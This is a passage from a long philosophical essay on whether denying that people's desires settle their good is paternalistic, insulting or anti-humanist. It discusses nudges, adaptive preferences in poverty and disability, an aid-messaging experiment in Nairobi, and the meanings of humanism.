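Arneson also argues from fairness. Some people are good at gathering information, weighing options and sticking to decisions, and others are bad at it, partly because of their genes and upbringing. Restrictions do little for the good choosers, who would have chosen well anyway, but may help the bad choosers a great deal. Since bad choosers also tend to have worse lives, anyone who gives priority to the worse-off has a reason to favour some restrictions. Arneson calls opposition to paternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". This turns the charge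 of elitism against the people who usually make it, since a barrister who never gambles too much risks nothing himself by defending everyone's freedom to gamble.

Arneson still wants governments to be cautious. Autonomy is on his list of goods, so an intervention that improves someone's health may leave them worse off overall by reducing their autonomy. Laws are blunt and will restrict many people who need no protection. Publicly treating some people as bad choosers also brands them as inferior, which makes them feel worse about themselves and less able to cope. The experiments on restrictive help give some support to this last worry.

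*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* questions whether Arneson is entitled to this caution. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflecting on them. The paper objects that when he appeals to autonomy to limit paternalism, he brings back the personal endorsement that he had denied was necessary. But Arneson can consistently deny that people must endorse every good for it to benefit them and still think that one good, autonomy, consists partly in endorsing one's goals. The paper acknowledges this difference but does not think it answers the objection. Its more serious complaint is that Arneson's limits are weak, because if autonomy is just one good among several, a large enough gain in the others will always outweigh it.

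The essay proposes a compromise called conditional objectivism. Something on the list benefits a person, even if she is indifferent to it, unless she would still reject it after reflecting sincerely, with full information and no psychological distortion. Samantha's poem therefore benefits her, because her reason for dismissing it would not survive such reflection. But if a government penalises people who do not live in a nuclear family because it believes close relationships are good for them, a woman who has thought hard about family life and still sees no value in it for herself can say that it would not benefit her. The government then has no principled ground for imposing it on her.

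This protects people with considered objections better than it protects everyone else. A man might agree that learning Italian would be good for him but never get round to it. He does not reject learning Italian, so on this theory it would benefit him, yet it would still be wrong for the state to force him to take evening classes. His right to decide protects him, as it does Lemaire's would-be philosopher. If that right is strong enough, it could protect the woman too, without any change to the theory of well-being.

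### Can advice be paternalistic?

Suppose the sister only talks to her brother and never phones the arcade. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed remonstrating, reasoning, persuading and entreating. Shiffrin likewise thinks that reasoned persuasion respects a person's agency. But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving people reasons can be paternalistic when the adviser distrusts their ability to recognise or weigh the reasons for themselves, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to deal with.

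Timing matters a great deal. If the man says he wants to think about his evenings, and his sister arrives the next morning with a list of eleven reasons to give up the machines, she leaves him little to work out for himself, though the reasons may all be good. Begon explains that on Tsai's view, someone can interfere with a person's autonomy by pre-empting his deliberation, without opposing anything he has decided.

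Philosophers who agree that advice can be disrespectful disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* attributes to Tsai the view that such advice is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that account, the sister may give her brother her eleven reasons if he wants to hear them, but should stop if he asks her to. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's inquiries to improve what they know or believe. The sister could leave her brother free to play and still take over his thinking about whether to play.

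Saying nothing can be disrespectful too. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that trying to change people's minds on moral questions by offering them reasons is an essential way of recognising that they are rational. If this is also true of questions about a person's own good, it is hard to maintain that tact requires silence. A sister who says nothing because she thinks her brother cannot follow an argument has a lower opinion of him than one who argues with him. So advising someone that a desire does not benefit them is not paternalistic in itself. It becomes objectionable when the adviser will not let the other person think or will not accept a refusal.

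### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody voices it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. He gets through a reception without drinking, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells it, and he sees that she thinks he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder argue that she wrongs him by believing this, not just by what she says or does. They also think moral considerations can raise the amount of evidence a belief requires, so the smell of wine may not be enough.

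If they are right, the man at the slot machines might complain about what his sister thinks of him, even if she never mentions it. Fox reports a contrary view from David Enoch, who argues that we are not morally entitled to have others think well of us. On his view, people's beliefs should depend on the evidence, and people can wrong us by how they act on those beliefs. If the wife had found six empty bottles under the bed, it would be strange to say that she owed it to her husband to go on believing that he was sober.

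One can hold the value claim on either view. The claim is about the value of the three hours, not the man's competence, and he may believe it himself. It is more personal in the case of the grass-counter, who knows the facts and thinks that counting is good for him. Anyone who denies this has to think he has made a mistake. But one can think someone mistaken about a hard philosophical question without thinking him incapable. Philosophers of well-being believe that most of their colleagues are mistaken about it, and they do not generally treat them as incapable. Basu and Schroeder's argument does count against people who hold such beliefs on flimsy evidence. Someone who concludes from a stranger's accent that his pastimes are empty may wrong him, even if she never says so.

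Fox doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. He thinks it is insulting because it fails to treat someone as an equal with a right to run his own life, but burglary is insulting for the same reason. Fox also argues that a paternalist's concern for the other person makes the insult milder, because it acknowledges that he matters. This argument applies better to the sister than to an official who has never met her brother. It partly excuses her, though it may not console her brother much, since people often mind disrespect more from those they are close to.

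### What may the state act on?

The state can compel people, so critics worry most about governments that adopt the value claim. A government might put a special tax on slot machines because it thinks they do people little good, and spend the money on opera. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong argues that states should not act on disputed views of the good life. He thinks even subsidies are usually paternalistic. If opera is worth the price, citizens could buy tickets themselves, so a government that taxes them to fund opera for their benefit seems to assume that they would choose badly. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats adults as if they lacked the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life.

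Joseph Raz rejects this kind of neutrality. He regards autonomy as an objective good that requires suitable mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options, so he thinks the state may help to provide those options. He accepts some paternalistic measures, provided they respect autonomy and help create the conditions for it. Steven Wall, in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998), also thinks that governments should help create conditions in which citizens can live worthwhile lives.

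A council can subsidise something without distrusting its citizens' judgement. Five thousand people in a town might love to have an opera house that none of them could build alone. A council that builds one is solving a coordination problem and may think very highly of their judgement. Quong could reply, rightly in this example, that the council is then responding to what citizens want, not to a theory about what is good for them. Such theories are harder to avoid when a council decides what schools should teach, since children do not yet know what they will want.

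One can accept the value claim and still agree with Quong about the state. Badhwar thinks that well-being has objective standards, but that governments should take no stand on what they are, because the question is controversial and the state should be impartial. She objects even to the proposal that the state should promote everyone's well-being as they themselves see it. People see it differently, and the state cannot have a separate policy for each person, so whatever it does will favour some of them.

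### "As judged by themselves"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have tried to design policies that help people without overriding their aims. They recommend nudges, which predictably change what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria can put the fruit at eye level and the cake lower down. An employer can enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out. Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism, and they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

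Many nudges are not paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition. A warning on a cigarette packet, for example, does not interfere with a smoker's liberty. Dworkin remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Sunstein and Thaler could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. Other nudges are more troubling because they exploit faulty reasoning. Pension enrolment, for example, works partly because people tend to stick with what they have, even when they could easily get something better. But not all of these nudges need to be secret. In a study of choices about end-of-life care, telling people that a default had been chosen to influence them did not weaken its effect.

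Public opinion is not a very good guide to which nudges are objectionable. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the political left supported nudges when the examples served liberal aims and opposed them when they served conservative ones, and people on the right did the reverse. Some people who call a policy manipulative may be objecting to its aim rather than its method.

The standard "as judged by themselves" has a deeper problem, which the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden describe in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes fruit or cake, whichever comes first. We cannot tell from her choices which she prefers, so economists who want to respect her own judgement try to work out what she would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Infante,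 Lecouteux and Sugden call this purifying her preferences. They argue that it assumes an inner rational agent, with stable and consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists have not found such an agent, and economists who purify preferences have not explained how it would reason its way to preferring fruit.

Even if the woman made no errors, she might still want whatever she sees first. She can know everything about the calories in the cake and reason flawlessly, and the cake may still tempt her more when it is at eye level. If so, there may be no fact about what she would choose "as judged by herself", and a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit first to benefit her is relying on his own view that her health matters more than the pleasure of cake. He may well be right, but he would be making the value judgement that this standard was supposed to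 make unnecessary.

The objection does not apply to every nudge. Many smokers have told their friends and doctors that they want to stop, and reminding them of this does not require a theory about their inner selves. The man at the slot machines is a harder case, because on Sundays he says that his evenings there are dull and on Mondays he wants to play. He has two conflicting judgements, so his sister cannot simply defer to him, and it would be convenient for her to decide that the one she agrees with is really his. But she could ask him on a Sunday whether he would like to put his name on the arcade's list of people to turn away. The manager who stops him on Monday would then be following his instructions, unless he had refused to sign, in which case his sister would know that even on Sundays he does not want to be stopped.

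## Does it insult people whose desires were shaped by hardship?

Unlike the man at the slot machines, who could spend his evenings elsewhere, some people want what they want partly because they never had a chance of anything better. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor or unjust options. Denying that satisfying these preferences benefits anyone can seem especially insulting, because the people who hold them have already had the worst options and are now told that something is wrong with their desires as well.

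### Sour grapes and small mercies

The philosopher Jon Elster started the modern debate with *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we measure how well off the fox is by whether he gets what he wants, he is no worse off without the grapes. Elster saw this as a serious problem for utilitarians. They want to distribute goods to satisfy people's wants, but a shortage of goods may already have shaped those wants.

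Elster objects to only some adjustments. A woman who cannot have children may deliberately train herself to care about other things, as a Stoic would advise. Elster calls this character planning. The fox, by contrast, never decides to stop wanting grapes and does not notice why he has stopped. Elster also suggests that we can rule out sour grapes when someone could easily have the grapes and still turns them down, since a lack of grapes cannot be the reason.

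The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that a beggar or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because it hurts to keep wanting things one will never get. He cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

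Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's ideas, describes several such women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. The women there earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, and she accepted this as the way things were. Near Mahbubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, women who had too little food and no reliable source of clean water did not think of themselves as malnourished. They began to protest only after a government programme gave them information about their situation.

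### A woman who eats last

Suppose a woman in a poor household cooks for six people, serves the other five first and eats whatever they leave, which is rarely enough. She is thin and tires easily. She tells a visiting health worker that she prefers it this way, and says the same to anyone else who asks.

A health worker who takes the woman at her word will conclude that she needs nothing and that the extra rice should go to a household that complains. The more thoroughly her family has taught her to expect little, the more harmless their treatment of her will look. The health worker could still call it unfair, since treatment can be unfair even when the person doesn't mind it. But it is hard to persuade anyone to change an arrangement that seems to harm nobody.

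If the health worker discounts the woman's answer, she can recognise the harm, but she seems to be treating the woman as a dupe. Someone who thinks the woman does not know her own mind about rice may also soon stop listening to her about contraception or her daughter's schooling.

Accepting that people are content can be disrespectful too. Robson (2021), in *'You can improve the policy by attending to people's dignity'*, describes experiments by the psychologists Nathan Cheek and Eldar Shafir on what they call the thick skin bias. Participants expected events such as having a nasty boss or being falsely accused of shoplifting to upset a man called Jordan less if he had grown up poor than if he had grown up rich. Teachers and mental health therapists showed the same bias, though Robson says there is little evidence that long-term poverty makes people more resilient. A health worker who says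 that the woman is used to being hungry may be making this mistake.

We can condemn the woman's hunger without accepting the value claim. Even a theory that counts every desire can imply that eating too little, like the fourth whisky, is bad overall if it leaves her too weak to work or carry her grandson.

### Making the best of bad options

Harriet Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), argues that the people in Nussbaum's examples do not really prefer deprivation. When someone chooses from a bad set of options, we learn only that she prefers her choice to the other options. Jayamma carried bricks because she needed the wages, which is no reason to think she would have turned down a better job.

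To know what the woman who eats last really prefers, we would have to know what she would do if there were plenty of rice. If she would fill her plate, then she prefers feeding her grandchildren to feeding herself. A desire theorist can say, without correcting her desires, that she is badly off because she lacks what she most wants, which is enough food for everyone.

Baber is probably right about many real cases, but her explanation does not cover a woman who would still take the smallest portion at a wedding with plenty of food. Baber argues that people who really have acquired a taste for worse conditions are usually better off if they get what they now want. This is plausible for a retired sailor who sleeps best in a narrow bunk, but less so for someone who has got used to eating too little, because hunger damages her body whatever she thinks of it.

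Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), gives a different reason why a woman might knowingly accept deprivation. She warns against caricaturing women as either prisoners of patriarchy, who obey only because others force them to, or dupes of patriarchy, who completely accept the values that oppress them. Her main example is the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, who belong to a Sufi community, live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They disliked the discomfort and the limits on their movement and education, but they also saw veiling as a sign of modesty and of their standing in the community. Narayan calls what they choose a bundle, because they want some parts of it, put up with the rest, and have no power to separate the two.

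The woman who eats last may have made a bargain like this. Perhaps eating last wins her mother-in-law's goodwill, which gives her a say in how the family spends its money. She would like both the goodwill and a full plate, but nobody is offering her both. If a charity made her eat first in front of the family, she might lose the goodwill, and she would be hungry again once its staff left.

Narayan's account is a strong objection to treating such women as dupes, but it does not refute the value claim. If a woman eats least as a concession in a bargain, she herself thinks that the hunger does her no good. She can reasonably resent an outsider's belief that only outsiders can see this. So the account counts mainly against the knowledge claim.

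### Which women do philosophers doubt?

Alison Jaggar objects to how Western philosophers choose and explain their examples. "Saving Amina" (2005) begins with Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman whom an Islamic court sentenced in 2002 to death by stoning for adultery. Many people in the West signed petitions on her behalf. BAOBAB, a Nigerian women's rights organisation helping her, asked them to stop because some petitions contained serious errors and might provoke a backlash. Jaggar criticises philosophers, including Nussbaum, for writing as if poor women's troubles came mainly from their own cultures. She points out that the policies of rich countries and international lenders also help keep these women poor.

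A mother in Birmingham might skip dinner so that her children can eat, and tell her friends that she isn't hungry. Most of her neighbours would blame her wages or her rent, and few would wonder whether English culture had deformed her desires. A philosopher who suspects adaptive preferences only when the mother lives in Bihar is treating very similar behaviour differently, and may also be overlooking the price of food.

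This is a good criticism of the philosopher, but both mothers would still be better off with dinner. Jaggar's argument is about who is responsible for a woman's poor options and which of them we should try to change. It gives us reason to look at wages and trade policy before we examine anyone's desires, but it does not imply that whatever a poor woman says she prefers is good for her.

### Disabled people who say they are content

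In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes discusses how others often refuse to believe disabled people who say they are content. In a study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999), more than half of the participants with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many non-disabled people doubt such reports and conclude that disabled people have simply got used to a misfortune. They treat the experience that makes disabled people the best-informed witnesses as a reason not to trust what they say.

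Barnes replies that we cannot dismiss this testimony as adaptation unless we already know that disability is bad for people, and the testimony is some of our best evidence about whether it is. She compares disabled people with gay people in a hostile society. A gay man may suffer insults and discrimination and still say he is glad to be gay. The better explanation is that being gay is not bad for him, though his neighbours' behaviour is. It would be wrong to infer that he has talked himself into liking a bad condition.

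Her argument shows that we cannot discredit a preference just by explaining where it came from. Everyone adjusts to what is available, and people who grow up far from the sea seldom want to be sailors. We also need independent evidence that what a person has adjusted to is bad for her. For the woman who eats last, a blood test showing anaemia would be evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how women should live.

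Such evidence is much harder to find against a deaf man who says he likes being deaf. A hearing test shows that he hears very little, which he already knows, but not that this makes his life worse. We might ask people who lost their hearing as adults, since they have lived both ways, like Mill's competent judges. But a sceptic could dismiss those who are content as having adapted too, much as Mill dismissed people who gave up poetry.

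Doctors face this problem when a patient's wishes seem to reflect years of illness or poor care. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* argues that, to evaluate such a preference, doctors should try to understand how the patient's outlook and the world she lives in have shaped each other since long before she came to the clinic. That would make it harder to dismiss her as irrational, but it would not always settle whether what she wants will benefit her, since a preference can make sense in someone's circumstances and still harm her.

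### Fasting and starving

Nussbaum answers the charge of disrespect by distinguishing capabilities from functionings. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but still has the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and thinks that governments should secure a basic level of each, but that adults should normally decide whether to use them.

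On this view, the government should make sure that the woman who eats last can eat enough. If she still takes the smallest portion, the government should leave that choice to her. It should help even if she is content now, but its help gives her an option she lacked without making her less free.

But securing the capability is harder than delivering rice. If the extra rice goes into the family pot, the husband and sons may eat it. A ration card in the woman's own name would help, but not if her mother-in-law takes it or stops speaking to her for using it. Someone has to judge whether the woman can eat more, and the only sure sign is that she does. A government that waits for that sign before treating the capability as secure comes close to requiring the functioning.

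Nussbaum's distinction is a better reply to the interference claim than to the charge of insult. She still denies that the woman's satisfaction shows that she is doing well, and the woman may resent this even if nobody makes her eat. It is also unclear which preferences Nussbaum distrusts because, as Terlazzo (2014) points out in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, she relies on the concept of an adaptive preference without ever clearly defining it. If a preference is adaptive whenever it goes against Nussbaum's list, then a woman who fasts when she has plenty of food has one too, and telling her that she is free to fast will not remove the suspicion. If a preference is adaptive only when bad options produced it, we need a way to find out whether they did.

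### Questioning a preference together

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines a person's preference as adaptive, in the troubling sense, if it meets three conditions. It is inconsistent with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that do not support flourishing, and they might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. Khader's conception of flourishing is deliberately minimal and vague, so people from many cultures could accept it.

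Khader denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. The woman who eats last may run the household's finances, bargain hard at the market and plan her children's marriages years ahead. It would be absurd to call her incapable of choosing because of what she puts on her own plate. She may even be a shrewd judge of what food the others need. The health worker has a reason to question this one preference, but that is not a reason to take over the woman's decisions.

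On Khader's approach, the health worker's suspicion is a reason to start a conversation, and what she learns should affect what she does next:

- If the woman believes that women need less food than men, the health worker can correct a factual mistake, as a friend might correct the bride about her sweetheart.
- If she is keeping the peace with her mother-in-law, she needs a better bargain, and she probably knows more than the health worker about how to get one.
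- If she eats while she cooks and takes a small plate out of politeness, there was no problem with her preference in the first place.
- If she thinks that she matters less than the others, the health worker can disagree with her, and might ask whether she would want her daughter to eat last.

The most convincing reply to the complaint that doubting a preference treats someone as a dupe is that people question the preferences of friends they respect, and listen to the answers. But the conversation may not be between equals. If a health worker controls a woman's ration cards, the woman has good reason to say whatever will please the worker, so a sudden change of mind is weak evidence that her old preference was bad for her.

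The woman may also find it hard to prove the health worker wrong. Suppose that after several long talks she still prefers to eat least. If she would keep that preference on reflection and in better conditions, it is not adaptive in Khader's sense. But the health worker can always say that conditions are still not good enough to tell. The health worker should therefore decide beforehand what answer would satisfy her, because otherwise she is still insisting on her own view, only more slowly.

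### Judging the options instead

Terlazzo has also tried to define adaptive preferences in a way that respects the people who hold them. She judges the options available to a person, not the option that person ends up preferring. If the woman must either go short of food or watch her grandchildren go short, her circumstances leave her insufficiently autonomous. A nun with a full larder may still freely choose to eat very little, and Terlazzo does not treat a life of self-denial as inherently defective.

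This moves the criticism from the woman to her circumstances, which is where Jaggar would want it. But we still need a view about which options people ought to have. Nobody thinks the woman lacks autonomy because she can't afford a yacht, and we can explain why food is different only by appealing to its importance in a human life. Some women might also resent being told they are not autonomous enough. One of Narayan's Pirzada women could say that she weighed her options carefully and chose the best one. She may accept that her options were bad and still regard the choice as entirely her own.

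In a later paper, *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Terlazzo argues that one adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who holds it, depending on the time from which we judge it. She appeals to transformative experiences, which change what people care about in ways they cannot fully foresee. Suppose the woman's self-respect depends on being the one who goes without. After her mother-in-law dies, the family begins to eat together, and a year later she would hate to go back. She may then think the old preference was bad for her, even though it fitted what gave her life meaning at the time.

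One can therefore doubt that eating last is good for the woman without claiming that she is confused about what she now values. But the argument also makes it harder to justify changing her. As with Lemaire's would-be philosopher, if she would be glad of the change only because it had given her different values, her later gratitude does not show that she was wrong before. She would also be less tired, though, so we do not have to rely on her gratitude alone.

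### The danger of stricter tests

Theorists who want to exclude adaptive preferences often make their tests for desires stricter. They might count the woman's desire only if she would still have it with full information, a better education and no pressure from her family. Mozaffar Qizilbash argues in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that a stricter test gives a government more room to override people's actual desires, because fewer of those desires pass it.

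The woman who eats last formed all her desires in the same household. If her upbringing disqualifies her desire to eat least, it may also disqualify most of what she cares about, such as her wish to spend money on a festival, to arrange her son's marriage or to stay in her village. Qizilbash adds that the highly idealised preferences on which Sunstein and Thaler rely cannot guide a paternalistic planner in practice, but could in principle justify intervention in a wide range of cases. He concludes that we should resist the liberal paternalist agenda in its present form.

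Sen and Sunstein both suggest that democratic deliberation could help people whose preferences have adapted to hardship, because they may revise those preferences when they discuss them in public. This is less high-handed than having an official work out what they would want. But a woman who eats after the rest of her family may also have to wait to speak at the village meeting, or may not speak at all. Discussion will help her only if someone first makes it safe for her to disagree with her family.

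Qizilbash's warning gives a reason to discount a desire on narrow grounds, such as evidence of malnutrition, instead of disqualifying every desire that a poor upbringing has influenced. It leaves open whether all adaptive preferences are good for the people who hold them. What the government then does also matters. If it gives the woman a ration card, she can still pass the rice to her grandchildren. But if it bans the festival so that she will spend the money on food, it takes away something she wanted because officials think they know what she would want if she had lived a different life.

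### What recipients hear

Even help that leaves people free can come with an insulting explanation. In a comment on FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024), a reader recalled turning down donated shoes as a child because the organisation called them help for the poor. The reader's family lived in a slum but did not consider itself poor. According to FinDev Gateway, the mission statements of 97 per cent of the 30 largest cash transfer programmes in Africa emphasise what recipients lack.

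*Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (Thomas, Otis and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such wording matters. In July 2017, the researchers gave 400 Kenyan shillings, about two days' wages, to each of 565 people in Kibera and Kawangware, two large informal settlements in Nairobi. Everyone could spend the money freely, but each person heard one of three randomly assigned messages about the organisation supposedly giving it. The experiment's public registration, *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017), gives the wording. In the first message, a Poverty Alleviation Organization wanted to help "the poor" meet their basic needs. In the second, an Individual Empowerment Organization believed that individuals "are wise and know best how to help themselves". In the third, a Community Empowerment Organization wanted people to improve their own lives and those of the people they cared about.

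Participants heard the message, received the money by phone and heard the message again. Those who had heard the poverty message then answered questions about their needs, and the others answered questions about their goals. The researchers measured how capable participants felt and how much stigma they expected. Participants also chose two short videos to watch from six, of which two taught business skills and four were entertainment. The table compares the two empowerment messages with the poverty message.

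| Message | People | Belief in own abilities | Stigma | Choice of business videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty alleviation | 189 | (comparison) | (comparison) | (comparison) |
| Individual empowerment | 174 | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Community empowerment | 202 | Higher | Lower | More often |

Both empowerment messages also made people more optimistic about rising in society. In Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), Thomas says the community message worked because people in these settlements can do well only if those around them also do well. In a separate online study, about 1,400 potential donors in the United States read one of the three messages and said how much of a possible $100 prize they would give. Robson reports that they offered about 37 per cent on average and the wording made little difference. So charities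 may not need to describe people as helpless to raise money.

Nobody in the experiment received the money without a message, so we cannot tell whether talk of poverty lowered people's confidence or talk of empowerment raised it. The researchers planned for groups of 175, which would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of the individual message. The other main outcomes Abraham lists are whether people would save some of the money for two weeks at 50 per cent interest and whether they would record the message to support the organisation. The paper's abstract reports no effect on either. Participants made their choices within a single session. Thomas (2022), in a dissertation on aid narratives, calls the evidence from her studies "initial".

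The results show how people responded to what they were told, not to what anyone believed about them. A donor who paid for the community message could privately think that the recipients were poor and needed help with basic things, and the recipients would have responded in the same way. None of the messages implied that people's desires did them no good, and even the poverty message described only a lack of money. If being called poor makes people expect more stigma, being told that their preferences are the product of oppression could well be worse, but the experiment did not test that.

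The health worker can therefore believe that eating last does the woman no good without announcing that the ration card is for women who have learned to accept deprivation. She does not have to flatter the woman by telling her that she always knows best. She could say that there is now enough rice for everyone in the house, including the cook. She could also ask other women in the village how this would sound. In another part of their research, Thomas and colleagues asked small groups of aid recipients to predict which message would best motivate people in their community to build skills, and the recipients' predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments did.

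## Is it anti-humanist to deny that people's desires settle what is good for them?

A health worker who speaks tactfully to the woman who eats last, and leaves her free to give her rice away, has probably avoided insulting or controlling her. But the health worker still believes that what is good for the woman does not depend simply on what the woman wants. A critic may find that belief itself anti-humanist, and ask what could settle what is good for people if their own desires do not.

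The charge of anti-humanism is less established than the charges of elitism and paternalism, which philosophers have long argued about under those names. The version discussed here combines related complaints, such as that objective values are alien to the people they are supposed to benefit, or that theorists of "true needs" have contempt for ordinary people. No particular critic is committed to it in this form.

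"Humanism" can mean that anything valuable is valuable because of what it can do for human lives. It can also mean that human feelings and choices are the final authority on what is valuable. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the charge of anti-humanism is much stronger on the second.

### Value that comes from human lives

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defends what he calls the humanistic principle. According to this principle, things are good or bad ultimately because of what they contribute, or could contribute, to human life and its quality. Macklem and Gardner (2006), in *Value, Interest, and Well-Being*, call a very similar doctrine value-humanism, and credit the classical utilitarians with reviving it and displacing a good deal of superstition. If value-humanism is true, an ancient ritual that does not and could not improve anyone's life has no value, however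 sacred people think it is.

A critic might try to get from this principle to the conclusion that every satisfied desire is a benefit:

1. Things are valuable only because of what they can contribute to human lives.
2. Getting what one wants always makes one's life better.
3. So satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it.

The conclusion follows from premise 2 alone, so premise 1, the humanist premise, adds no support. Desire theorists accept premise 2 and their opponents deny it. A hedonist can accept premise 1 and say that only pleasure makes people's lives better. Hooker can accept it and say that friendship and knowledge do so too. Both can agree with desire theorists that the man's evenings at the slot machines are good only if they add something to his life, and still disagree about whether three dull hours do.

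Macklem and Gardner think humanists should reject premise 2. In their view, something is in a person's interests only if it is valuable and she has the capacity to share in its value. It serves her well-being only if it also advances her personal goals. Suppose someone had made a beautiful set of golf clubs for the painter Paul Gauguin when he was fourteen. The clubs would have been valuable, but they would not have been in his interests unless he had the capacity to excel at golf. Even then, they would not have served his well-being unless he made golf one of his goals. So this theory does not support an uncle who wants to drag Gauguin from his easel to the golf course. But it also implies that advancing a person's goals is not enough to serve her well-being. Macklem and Gardner say desire theorists concentrate on people's goals and overlook value and capacity.

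Their reason is that goals matter because life is short. Gauguin could not do everything worth doing, so he had to choose, and his goals were what he chose. This explains why even a very talented person needs goals, but a desire theorist can say more simply that painting was good for Gauguin because he cared about it more than anything else. To choose between these explanations, we need a case where someone cares deeply about something that has no other value. The grass-counter may be one, but people disagree about him.

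Macklem and Gardner's conditions do not settle whether counting grass benefits him either. They imply that it does only if it is valuable. But on their version of humanism, whether counting grass is valuable depends on whether it could make somebody's life go better, and that depends in part on whether it is valuable. These claims are consistent, but we need some other way to judge whether counting grass is worthwhile. People can disagree about that as much under their theory as under an objective list.

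Macklem and Gardner's view looks least humanist when they discuss James Joyce. Instead of the difficult *Finnegans Wake*, Joyce could have written a sequel to *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, which far more people would have enjoyed. Macklem and Gardner argue that if the value of the *Wake* justified writing it, some value goes beyond what serves anyone's actual interests. They still count this as humanism, because the book is valuable only if some possible human being could live up to it. They also don't think everyone should try to. People who will never appreciate the *Wake* waste their time struggling with it, and people who could appreciate it may have other good things to do. On this view, a barrister cannot argue that opera would be good for a cleaner merely because opera is great.

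Macklem and Gardner believe that much distrust of objective values comes from a fear that such values are alien to us, like the demands of an unyielding God. They reply that values serve people by giving them something to live for and standards to live up to. This is a good reply for someone looking for a purpose, but it is less comforting to the grass-counter, who already has something to live for and is now told that it may have no value.

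The philosopher Theunissen applies a similar idea to human beings. She thinks that things are valuable because they are beneficial, and that people are valuable because they can be beneficial for themselves. They can lead flourishing lives because they have ends that give their actions a point. People's own ends are therefore central to her explanation of why people matter. But one can accept this explanation and still think that some ends, such as owning more than one's neighbours, do little for the people who achieve them.

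### When people have the final say

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses "humanism" in the other sense, for the belief that human feelings and choices, rather than gods or scriptures, are the highest source of authority. The slogans he uses to sum it up include "the voter knows best" in politics and "the customer is always right" in economics.

Anyone who says that some desires do not benefit people rejects humanism in this sense, so here the charge is accurate. But as with elitism, the charge is an objection only if the rejected view is true.

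Harari's slogans support that view less than they seem to. They are about who gets to decide, and people can have that authority without choosing well, as with Clark's pension. An election settles who will be president, but it does not make the winner good at the job. A shopkeeper who says that the customer is always right will exchange a pair of shoes without arguing, but may still think that the first pair suited the customer better.

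Feelings and choices can also conflict. The man at the slot machines is bored after the first hour but chooses to keep playing. The later hours do him good if his choices are the final authority, but not if his feelings are. A humanist of this kind therefore has to say which of the two has that authority. Harari, who describes this humanism without endorsing it, raises a similar difficulty. He cites psychological research suggesting that the self that lives through an experience often disagrees with the self that later tells a story about it.

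There is a better argument for the view that desires settle what is good for us. If no god or purpose of the universe makes anything good for us, then what is good for us must depend on something about us, and desires are an obvious candidate. It is plausible that our good depends on something about us, but human beings have bodies, feelings, abilities and relationships as well as desires. Hunger is bad for the woman who eats last because of what it does to her body, and we do not need to look beyond human beings to explain that. Perfectionists, who stress human capacities, base their account of what is good for us on facts about human beings at least as much as desire theorists do.

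Many opponents of the desire theory accept the resonance constraint, which implies that facts about bodies and capacities matter to a person only if she cares about them. A critic may raise this as an objection, but the constraint does not imply that whatever appeals to a person benefits her.

### Humanism and knowledge of human nature

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm tried to combine humanism with objective knowledge of what is good for people. In *Man for Himself* (1947), he contrasts humanistic ethics with authoritarian ethics, in which an authority decides what is good, mainly to suit its own interests, and disobedience is the worst sin. In humanistic ethics, human beings set the standards themselves, and "good" means good for human beings.

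Fromm thinks people can want, and even enjoy, things that damage them, such as submitting to a tyrant, so wanting something does not make it good for them. He compares living well to arts like medicine and engineering, which rely on a science. The art of living relies on the science of human nature. Some ways of living stunt people's powers to love and to think even if they chose to live that way, just as some bridges fall down whatever their engineers hoped.

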